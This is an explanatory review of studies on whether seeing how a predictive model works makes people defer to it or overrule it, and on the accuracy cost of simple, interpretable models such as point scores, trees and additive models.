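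## When does seeing how a model works make people overrule it, and when does it make them defer?

People who could see the apartment formula deferred to it even when it was badly wrong, and people with a simple score function relied on it more than people with an equivalent rule relied on theirs. In a field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, however, employees more often overruled an algorithm they could understand than one they couldn't (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*).

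### A recommendation that people could take apart

At Tapestry, which then owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, allocators decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school, describes the two algorithms that advised them. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the other half it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

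Suppose the average gives last week a weight of 0.5, the week before 0.3 and the week before that 0.2 (these weights are invented). A store that sold 12, 4 and 5 handbags in those weeks gets a recommendation of

$$0.5 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.2$$

An allocator can see that nearly three-quarters of this comes from last week, which the machine-learning model doesn't show. If they remember a street festival near the store, they may decide that the 12 was a fluke and send 5 handbags instead. They may be right, but if the bag is becoming popular, the store will run out.

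DeStefano and colleagues call this behaviour overconfident troubleshooting. People reject a recommendation because they think they understand how it was produced better than they do. The evidence comes from 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. According to Brown, allocators often made up stories about how the model's inputs had led to its output, then overruled the model because of them. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling led to more frequent stockouts, lower sales and lower revenue. Brown doesn't give the size of these effects, so the losses could have been small.

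### Was it the visible workings?

The losses suggest that the allocators' corrections were often bad. They don't show that the allocators made those corrections because they could see how the algorithm worked, since the two algorithms differed in several other ways.

The algorithms differed in the information they used. An allocator who knows that the three-week average ignores next week's promotion has a good reason to change its recommendation, and less reason to change the recommendation of a model that accounts for promotions. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, which partly answers this objection, but models that are equally accurate overall can still make different mistakes. If the three-week average made more of the mistakes that allocators believed they could spot, they would have corrected it more often even without seeing how it worked.

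Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues think this mattered because people who feel uncertain look to others with the same experience. In a passage that Brown quotes, they attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of this involvement and a model that nobody could interrogate, so they see the hidden workings as only part of the cause.

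The three-week average may also have had a worse reputation than the new model. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) report that Tapestry was in the middle of replacing the average with that model, a recurrent neural network (a kind designed for sequences such as weekly sales). Allocators could have remembered the average's failures or thought it too crude for the job. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same model and showing only some of them how it works.

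### Ordering bread without knowing the demand

Altintas and colleagues ran roughly that experiment online in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. They analysed data from 609 college graduates from Mechanical Turk, who each managed an imaginary bread shop and earned a bonus that depended on its profit. Every day, participants ordered loaves before knowing the day's demand.

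This is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which the best order often looks wrong once demand is known. Suppose a loaf costs $1 and sells for $4 (again, invented prices). An extra loaf is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above one in four. In the experiment's high-uncertainty version, demand was equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 950 loaves, so the best order at these prices would be 725. If only 300 customers come, that order leaves 425 loaves unsold and makes $475, whereas an order of 300 would have made $900. A manager who judges the order by that one day will think it was a mistake.

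In the low-uncertainty version, demand stayed between 450 and 550. The researchers told participants that demand was random but not what the range was.

Of the 609 participants, 93 worked without AI. The other 516 received AI advice for 30 rounds. In each round they entered their own order, saw the AI's, and then chose one of the two. The AI used an algorithm that adjusted its recommendations according to past sales, and in the last five rounds its orders were about 3% away from the best order. It earned significantly more than the participants in every group, and only 52 of the 609 beat it. On average, people would have made about 10% more profit by always following it. The gain would have been 3% with low uncertainty and 27% with high uncertainty.

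The groups differed in what they learned about the AI. The table gives the share of rounds in which they took its order.

| What people learned | People | All rounds | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information only (black box) | 95 | 45.2% | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| The reasoning behind its design | 98 | 46.5% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| Its workings, step by step as a tree | 95 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 46.1% |
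| Both the reasoning and the tree | 101 | 35.7% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Its running profit beside their own | 127 | 48.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

The 39.9% is probably a misprint for 37.9%. The two figures to its right, from groups of 48 and 47 people, average 37.9%. The paper's p-values also fit 37.9% but not 39.9%.

Altintas and colleagues describe both groups that saw the tree as following the AI significantly less than the black-box group. The p-value is 0.015 for the tree with the reasoning, but 0.074 for the tree alone, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05.

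The evidence against the tree is stronger than these two comparisons suggest, because two groups saw it and two otherwise similar groups didn't. A rough calculation from the published averages, using 37.9%, gives an effect of about 9 percentage points (p ≈ 0.001). Explaining the reasoning behind the design made almost no difference, so people evidently reacted to seeing how the model worked, not just to having more to read.

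### Did people think they could beat the algorithm?

Altintas and colleagues attribute the drop to "computational overconfidence", meaning that someone who can work out how the AI reaches its number may come to believe they can work out a better one. Participants' written comments support this explanation, which closely resembles the troubleshooting at Tapestry. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether they expected to earn more than the AI, so the overconfidence is an inference.

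When the two groups that saw the tree are taken together, the drop is about 9 points at both levels of uncertainty, which doesn't support their further suggestion that the problem is worse when demand varies little. The tree alone had the larger effect when uncertainty was low and the combination did when it was high, but this looks more like chance than a pattern.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the tree taught people to order as the AI did, which would be less worrying. Participants had to keep their own order or take the AI's, so a person who ordered 500 loaves when the AI recommended 505 had little reason to switch, but still counted as rejecting the advice. People who had learned to order this way could have rejected the advice more often without losing money. In the pilot for the apartment experiments, people who had seen a formula soon gave first estimates close to the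 model's. This explanation is more plausible when demand stays between 450 and 550 loaves than when it ranges over 900. The experiment ended with ten rounds without the AI, which could have shown whether people had learned its method, but the paper doesn't report how each group did in them.

Uncertainty about demand had a clearer effect on reliance overall. People followed the AI in 48% of rounds when demand varied widely and 38% when it didn't. But they trusted it less when uncertainty was high, rating their trust at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 when it was low. Altintas and colleagues think people followed the AI more anyway because they trusted their own judgment even less.

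In the paper's fitted trend, people facing high uncertainty started out relying on the AI about 27 points more than the others, but the gap had closed by around the 25th round with the AI. The researchers suspect people judged each recommendation by how close it came to that day's demand, which is the wrong test for an order meant to make the most profit over many days.

### Showing results instead of workings

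If that is what went wrong, running totals of profit should help, because they show the result that matters. The group that saw these totals followed the AI in 48.2% of rounds, which was not significantly more often than the black-box group did (p = 0.44). Their trust in the AI was higher, at 4.8 compared with 4.1 in the black-box group.

Even the gain in trust may not be due to the feedback. Altintas and colleagues recruited the feedback group in September 2022, four months after the others, so they didn't randomly assign who got the feedback. By then, the mix of people on Mechanical Turk may have changed, or the same people may have changed their minds about AI.

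Feedback can also persuade people only if it shows the model doing better than they do. With low uncertainty, always following the AI would have raised profits by just 3%, so the two totals would have stayed close. With high uncertainty, the gap would have been larger, and the feedback group followed the AI about 5 points more than the black-box group did, though this difference could also easily be chance.

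*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* tested how interpretability and outcome feedback affected trust in a prediction task. Interpretability did not robustly improve trust, while feedback had a larger and more reliable effect. Similarly, the bread sellers who saw running profits showed higher trust.

### Choosing a model before seeing its answers

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that seeing how a model works makes people less willing to use it. In the experiment, 280 people on Prolific predicted how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour. The model was additive, with six inputs such as temperature and time of day. Half the participants could see how it worked from a plot of each input's contribution. Everyone learned that its predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average.

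Most participants had to decide once, before the first of 20 predictions, whether to use the model or work alone. Among those who had seen the plots, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those with a black box (p = 0.72). Being allowed to change the model's predictions had a much larger effect. When people could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't change the predictions (p = 0.003).

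The result is too imprecise to contradict the bread experiment. With 180 people making the choice, the data are compatible with anything from about 11 points less use of the transparent model to 18 points more, including a drop of 9 points.

The design also gave participants little chance to troubleshoot the model. They saw the plots once, before they knew that they would have to choose, and they chose before seeing any prediction. They could therefore object only to the model in general, unlike an allocator at Tapestry, who could object to a particular number of handbags.

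People who had seen the plots made slightly smaller errors, an average of 109 bicycles compared with 116 for those who had not, and they did better whether or not they could adjust the predictions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting an effect of this size would take nearly 1,300 people. If the effect is real, people may have learned from the plots when bicycles are in demand, which would help even those who chose not to use the model.

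### Explanations of used-car prices

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that transparency raises reliance more readily than it corrects mistaken beliefs. Its 200 participants judged whether twelve used cars cost more than $15,000, with advice from a random forest (a black box that combines many decision trees). The researchers altered some inputs so that the advice was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP values, which are post-hoc explanations, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of showing people a whole model.

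The conclusion is also stronger than the data. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were more likely to switch to its advice, both from a right answer to a wrong one (0.173) and from a wrong answer to a right one (0.174). The researchers base their contrast on trust and on holding the AI responsible, which predicted only the harmful switches. The study did not randomize how transparent people found the AI, so these associations may not be causal. The link between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was too weak to distinguish from zero.

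### How hard is it worth thinking?

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, offer a mathematical theory of when an explanation changes reliance. They assume that thinking is costly and that a person does only as much of it as the decision is worth. For a loan officer who gains equally from every correct decision, it works like this:

1. The officer starts with a belief, for example that an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying.
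2. A machine recommends approval. The machine is either good, and always right, or bad, and no better than a coin toss. If the officer thinks both are equally likely, the recommendation raises the chance of repayment to 75%.
3. An explanation hints at whether the machine is good or bad. The level of explainability is the chance that this hint is correct, from 50% (worthless) to 100% (conclusive).
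4. The officer revises the 75% in light of the hint and decides whether to study the application. If the officer is already sure enough, they stop and act on their belief. Otherwise they keep thinking until they are.

How sure is sure enough depends on λ, the cost of thinking. The officer stops once the chance of repayment is above

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}$$

or below 1 minus this number. If λ is 0.72, the two limits are 80% and 20%. The table applies the paper's formulas to this officer.

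| Chance that the hint is correct | Wrong advice followed, per 100 decisions | Right advice rejected, per 100 decisions | Correct decisions | Mental effort (no explanation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.3 | 1.7 | 80 | 100 |
| 55% | 18.3 | 1.7 | 80 | 97 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 4.2 | 87.5 | 152 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 90 | 156 |

A weak hint moves the officer from 75% to either 77.5% or 72.5%. Both are inside the limits, so the officer still studies the application until reaching 80% or 20%. The hint saves a little effort on average but doesn't change how often the officer is right.

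A strong reassuring hint can make the officer 95% sure, enough to approve without further thought. A strong worrying hint puts the officer back at 55%, with almost everything left to work out. The officer now catches more of the bad machine's mistakes, so overreliance falls, but underreliance rises because the officer sometimes gets a worrying hint about a good machine and rejects correct advice. The worrying cases also take so much thought that total effort goes up by half.

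According to *Beyond the Black Box*, explanations matter more when people have less capacity to think, when the task is complex and when less is at stake. Extra effort tends to arise when someone is short of time, has a complex task and doubts the machine.

In the basic theory, a better explanation never increases overreliance. In an extension, the good machine sometimes makes mistakes, and how often depends on whether its explanation is reassuring. If the advice is more accurate when the explanation is reassuring, better explainability makes people more inclined to follow the machine's advice. As long as they still think about every case, their total number of mistakes stays the same, but more of them come from following wrong advice. If the advice is less accurate when the explanation is reassuring, overreliance falls instead.

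### When people misjudge what an explanation tells them

Boyacı and colleagues' theory correctly predicts that people who can see a model's workings will reject more good advice, as they did at Tapestry and the bread shop. But it also predicts better decisions overall, and at Tapestry decisions got worse. The theory is probably wrong there because it assumes people know exactly how informative an explanation is, which rules out overconfident troubleshooting.

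Now suppose the officer gets a worthless hint but believes it is correct 90% of the time. The officer should still be 75% sure. Instead, a reassuring hint makes the officer 95% sure and leads them to stop thinking too early, while a worrying one leaves them only 55% sure and leads them to reject good advice too often. Overrating what the explanation reveals can therefore cause either deference or overruling, depending on whether the model's workings look right.

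This goes beyond the published theory, but it fits the experiments fairly well. The apartment formula's price per bathroom looked reasonable, and people who saw it deferred too much. A three-week average that depends heavily on one unusual week looks wrong to an allocator who has an explanation for that week. In both cases, people could learn only a limited amount from the visible workings about how good the particular recommendation was.

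The studies also differ in ways that could explain the results without any such theory.

| Study | People and task | Uncertainty | Own answer first? | Effect of showing workings or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeStefano and colleagues | Professional allocators, sending stock to stores | High, as allocators saw it | Yes, at least in their heads | Accepted advice less often, and sales fell |
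| Altintas and colleagues | Graduates online, ordering bread | Low or high, set by the researchers | Yes | Followed advice about 9 points less often |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Laypeople online, predicting bicycle rentals | Model off by 80 bicycles on average | No | No clear effect on choosing the model |
| Matschak and colleagues | Laypeople online, classifying car prices | Advice wrong half the time | Yes | No clear direct effect on switching (post-hoc explanations) |

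People don't seem to need expertise to overrule a model, because the bread sellers were amateurs. The evidence that uncertainty leads to overruling is mixed. DeStefano and colleagues limit their finding to conditions that allocators perceived as highly uncertain, but people were about as reluctant to follow the tree when demand was steady as when it wasn't.

A more promising explanation is that people overrule a transparent model when they have already formed their own answer. In both studies where people overruled one, they already had a number of their own, which gave them something to defend and a reason to look for faults in the model's. But people also committed to an estimate first in the third apartment experiment, and seeing the coefficients didn't make them follow the model less. The apartment participants saw no sale prices during the test, while the bread sellers found out every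 day how many loaves they had sold. Perhaps people need both an answer of their own and a run of noisy results before they believe they can do better than a model they understand.

That would complicate the recommendation to have people make their own estimate before they see a model's prediction. Estimating first may protect them from a model's worst mistakes, but the bread sellers did so in every round and still turned down most of the algorithm's advice, even though it earned more than nearly all of them.

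## Do people find simple models easier to understand than black boxes, and what does simplicity cost in accuracy?

Supporters of transparent models usually assume people understand them better than black boxes. Critics often accept this, but object that simple models predict less accurately. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both assumptions in *It's Just Not That Simple*, with models of the kind a school or tax office might use.

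One dataset covered 1,044 Portuguese students, and the models predicted who would fail their final year. The other covered 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the models predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to send inspectors. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one transparent model (a decision tree drawn as a diagram, or a linear regression written as a formula) and one black box (a random forest, with or without a SHAP diagram for that case). Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall, so even people who used the black box without SHAP saw a little more than its inputs and output.

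For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house. They then named the input that mattered most to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

### The tree and the formula gave different results

Bell and colleagues conclude that people understood transparent models and black boxes about equally well. When people predicted the model's answer, the difference was not significant in either domain (p = 0.296 in both). The test statistics for the two domains are also identical, which may be a copying error. The test result implies that 33 of 160 people were right about only one of their two models, with 20 right about one kind and 13 about the other. With one question per model, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

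The averages also hide differences within each category. For houses, people predicted the tree's answer significantly better than the formula's (p = 0.002) or the plain black box's (p < 0.001). The tree's advantage over the formula fits Slack and colleagues' finding that trees are easier to simulate than weights. People did slightly better with the black box that had SHAP diagrams than with the tree, but the difference was not significant. For students, none of the other three displays differed significantly from the tree.

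Participants could also have answered from what they knew about schools or houses. A teacher who sees low first-year grades can guess that the student will fail, and an accurate model will usually predict the same. Bell and colleagues compare this to operating a television without knowing how it produces a picture. But such knowledge is least reliable when the model makes a strange mistake, as it did with the three-bathroom apartment.

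The table shows how well people answered the question about the most important input, counting first-year grade and house grade as correct. The last column gives the share of people whose average confusion rating was at least 4 out of 5.

| Display | Right input, students | Right input, houses | Confused, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 26% | 27% |
| Linear formula | 94% | 85% | 53% |
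| Black box | 87% | 63% | 20% |
| Black box with SHAP | 96% | 85% | 38% |

With the tree, many people chose the input in the tree's first question or in one of its last, even though the researchers had told them how important each input was. But a tree diagram doesn't show overall importance, and people can follow a path without knowing it. The researchers also acknowledge that their question confused some participants because it showed a single house while asking about the whole model.

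For houses, these answers add up to 120 of 160 right with a black box and 91 of 160 with a transparent model. The paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.108), but a gap this large among 160 people should have given a much smaller p-value. Either the test or the table probably contains a mistake.

How understandable the linear formula seemed depended on the measure. Nearly everyone in the education study could name its most important input, but more than half found it confusing, and people were relatively poor at predicting its answers. Across both domains, people rated the transparent models as significantly more confusing than the black boxes, although according to the paper's discussion, none of the four measures showed a difference.

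Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, because participants who felt confused also predicted the models' answers less well. But participants may instead have felt confused because they couldn't work out the answers.

### Asking people whether they understand

Many studies only ask people for ratings. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues showed medical students pictures of how five kinds of model had reached particular predictions. One group of 100 students rated models that diagnosed heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and another 101 rated models that looked for tumours in brain scans. The table gives each model's median rating for how good its explanation was, from 1 to 7, and its accuracy, which the students didn't see.

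| Model | Rating, heart | Accuracy, heart | Rating, brain | Accuracy, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

A support vector machine separates two groups with a boundary, which in this study could be curved. The students rated linear regression well below the tree, although textbook rankings usually treat it as the easiest model to interpret. Herm and colleagues suggest that some students lacked the background to read the regression's display.

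The forest's high rating is a reason to be cautious about this method. The forest contained 100 trees, but the students rated a readable picture of only some of them, and nobody could have worked out the forest's output from that picture.

In a second experiment, 98 other medical students rated explanations of the neural network for brain scans. Without an explanation, the network's median rating was again 2. When the researchers highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction, or showed similar scans, the rating rose to 6, which is higher than the tree's rating for the same kind of scan and equal to the tree's rating for heart disease. These explanations were post-hoc, so the network was still a black box. Herm and colleagues expect ratings to correlate with understanding and performance, but say they measured neither.

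Other research gives reasons to doubt that link. The people who felt more confident in the two-input apartment model didn't follow it more closely. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) discusses explanations that give one change that would have altered the model's answer, such as a particular higher income. It reports that earlier studies fairly consistently found that people felt they understood more after seeing such explanations, but several found no improvement when they tested that understanding. In the paper's own experiment, explanations that gave a single value produced no significant gain in tested understanding, while those that gave a range of values did.

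Researchers still publish studies that rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss and Schmitt, 2026), language models wrote text to accompany charts that explained a model's predictions. The text raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The result is useful if people avoid the charts because they look intimidating, but clear prose could also make people feel informed without helping them predict what the model will do.

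### Select, regress and round

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy without participants by testing it on data that wasn't used to build it. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for building very small score functions and compared them with much larger models. The designer first chooses k, the maximum number of inputs the score may use, and M, the maximum number of points.

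1. Select. Start with no inputs and repeatedly add the one that improves the fit most, until there are k.
2. Regress. Fit a logistic regression to those inputs, using a method called the lasso, which shrinks the weights and can set some to zero.
3. Round. Rescale the weights so that the largest is M, ignoring its sign, and round each to a whole number:

$$w_j = \text{Round}\left(\frac{M\beta_j}{\max_i|\beta_i|}\right)$$

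Suppose a lender's regression gives weights of 1.9 for a missed payment, 0.7 for a new job and 0.3 for a low income (invented numbers), and M is 3. Rescaling the weights so that the largest equals M gives 3, 1.1 and 0.47. These round to 3, 1 and 0 points, so low income no longer affects the score.

Jung and colleagues' main example predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. They chose the two inputs from existing knowledge instead of using the first step, and allowed up to 10 points:

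| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

If the cut-off is 10.5, the court releases anyone with a lower score without bail. A 24-year-old with one missed court date scores 12 and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with two missed dates scores 10 and does not.

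The researchers applied this rule to about 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences. Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. The rule would have released 84%, and an estimated 13.6% would have missed a court date. A random forest with 64 inputs did almost exactly as well.

The 13.6% is an estimate because nobody knows what defendants would have done if a judge had released them instead of setting bail. Jung and colleagues tested how much the estimate would change if judges had acted on information missing from the records, and it typically moved by about one percentage point or less. A bigger limitation for a court is that the study had the rule decide every case by itself. A judge who sees the score can overrule it, and the study didn't test whether judges would do so in the right cases.

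### Most of the loss came from the straight lines

Jung and colleagues then tested the full method on 22 public datasets with between 11 and 93 inputs. They varied the number of inputs in the score from one to ten and the maximum size of the weights from one to three. With at most five inputs and weights between −3 and 3, the average AUC was 87%, compared with 92% for a random forest that used every input. This means that when comparing one case of each kind, the score ranks the two in the wrong order 13% of the time, and the forest 8%.

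The researchers describe this gap as smaller than one might have thought. That is fair for a score that fits on an index card, although the forest makes nearly 40% fewer ranking mistakes. They kept only problems that a person could plausibly learn from the listed inputs and left out tasks such as image recognition, so the results don't show how large the gap is for images.

Rounding the weights and dropping inputs explain little of the gap. Rounding to whole numbers between −3 and 3 lowered AUC by less than one percentage point for every number of inputs from one to ten. The five-input score did about as well as a logistic regression that used all the inputs and exact weights. The forest's advantage must therefore come mostly from patterns that a weighted sum can't describe, such as a risk that rises and then falls with age. A more careful search for whole-number weights doesn't seem to help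 either. Ustun and Rudin's method, with up to six hours of computing time per model, reached the same average accuracy as the recipe, 86%.

To explain why crude weights do so little damage, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as adding random noise to a good score. If the score has a bell-shaped distribution among positive cases and another, equally wide, among negative ones, then

$$\text{AUC after} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC before})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

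Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the score within each group. If the AUC starts at 90%, it falls only to 87% when γ is 0.25, because a little noise rarely reverses the order of two cases whose scores were far apart. When γ is 1, it falls to 82%. Jung and colleagues call the AUC comparable for γ up to 1, but many lenders would notice a loss of eight points.

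### Do curves close the gap?

Additive models with a curve for each input can capture some of the patterns that a weighted sum misses. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran 68,500 models to compare seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables. The most accurate model therefore need not be a black box, though a transparent model may still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

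*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, also found that neither generalised additive models nor neural networks performed consistently better on real tabular data. But neural networks may be too weak a benchmark, because the review cites studies in which combinations of many decision trees outperformed them on such data.

Black boxes are also becoming more accurate. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a neural network called TabPFN-3 predicted loan defaults better than CatBoost, one of the strongest tree-based methods, on 13 of 14 datasets. Additive models that matched the black boxes of 2024 may be less accurate than TabPFN-3.

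The transparent models that do well in these comparisons are often not the ones people can work through by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, such as prices, an elaborate additive model called an explainable boosting machine came first, and linear regression was near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods performed about equally well. Kruschel and colleagues judged the readability of their additive models by examining the plots, without testing users, so combining their result with experiments on short formulas or small trees can't show that a model can be both easy to use and as accurate as a black box.

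Bell and colleagues' datasets show how much the choice of simple model can matter. In the table, "found" means the share of failing students or expensive houses among the quarter of cases the model ranked highest. The cutoff is a quarter because the school could tutor only a quarter of its students and assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses.

| Model | Students: correct | Students: found | Houses: correct | Houses: found |
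|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 80% | 89% | 77% |
| Random forest | 87% | 79% | 89% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 78% | 88% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 57% | 86% | 70% |
| Always the more common answer | 77% | – | 75% | – |

The regressions lose very little accuracy, but the tree finds far fewer of the students at risk. About 240 students failed, so a school that used the tree instead of the logistic regression would miss roughly 50 more of them. All the figures for students are somewhat too high, because the records of absences and past failures included the year the models were predicting.

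Bell and colleagues emphasise a larger advantage for black boxes, XGBoost's 7-point lead in precision on the housing data. Precision is the share of flagged houses that really were expensive. About a quarter of all houses were expensive, so when a model flags a quarter of the houses, its precision should equal the share of expensive houses it finds. Both figures are 74% for linear regression, but XGBoost has a precision of 85% and finds 77% of the expensive houses. The researchers apparently calculated XGBoost's precision on a shorter list, so the 3-point lead in the table is the fairer comparison.

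### Should a simple model be the default?

Rudin favors interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) holds that simple, accurate models exist for many real-world datasets. If a small model predicts as well as a black box, hiding the workings gains nothing, and anyone who wants to use the black box should first have to show that it predicts more accurately.

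This case for transparent models doesn't require every user to understand them. One doctor who notices that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk can get the model corrected for everyone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw in their apartment formula by reading it, even though most of their participants failed to correct for it. This weakens the objection from Bell and colleagues' results, because their study tested users who had a few minutes with a model, not specialists assigned to find its faults.

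The argument against simple models is that when they are less accurate, their extra mistakes can harm people. Babic and Cohen (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Explainability* that choosing an interpretable model can mean choosing a less accurate one, in medicine and elsewhere. A missed tumour harms the patient whether or not the doctor could follow the model's reasoning, and transparency helps only if someone uses it to catch a mistake. In Herm and colleagues' study of brain scans, the neural network was right 89% of the time and the decision tree 58%, when always answering "no tumour" would have been right 55% of the time. Students found the tree easier to read, but that would not justify a hospital preferring it when it is so much less accurate.

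Babic and Cohen want people to be open about the accuracy lost by using a simple model. They don't recommend that hospitals instead use black boxes with explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold". The loss is easier to assess for data in tables, where a developer can fit both kinds of model and measure the difference on the decision that matters. With Bell and colleagues' data, a school that used a logistic regression instead of XGBoost would miss about two percentage points more of the students at risk, which seems acceptable for a model that anyone can inspect. With the tree, it would miss 23 points more than with XGBoost.
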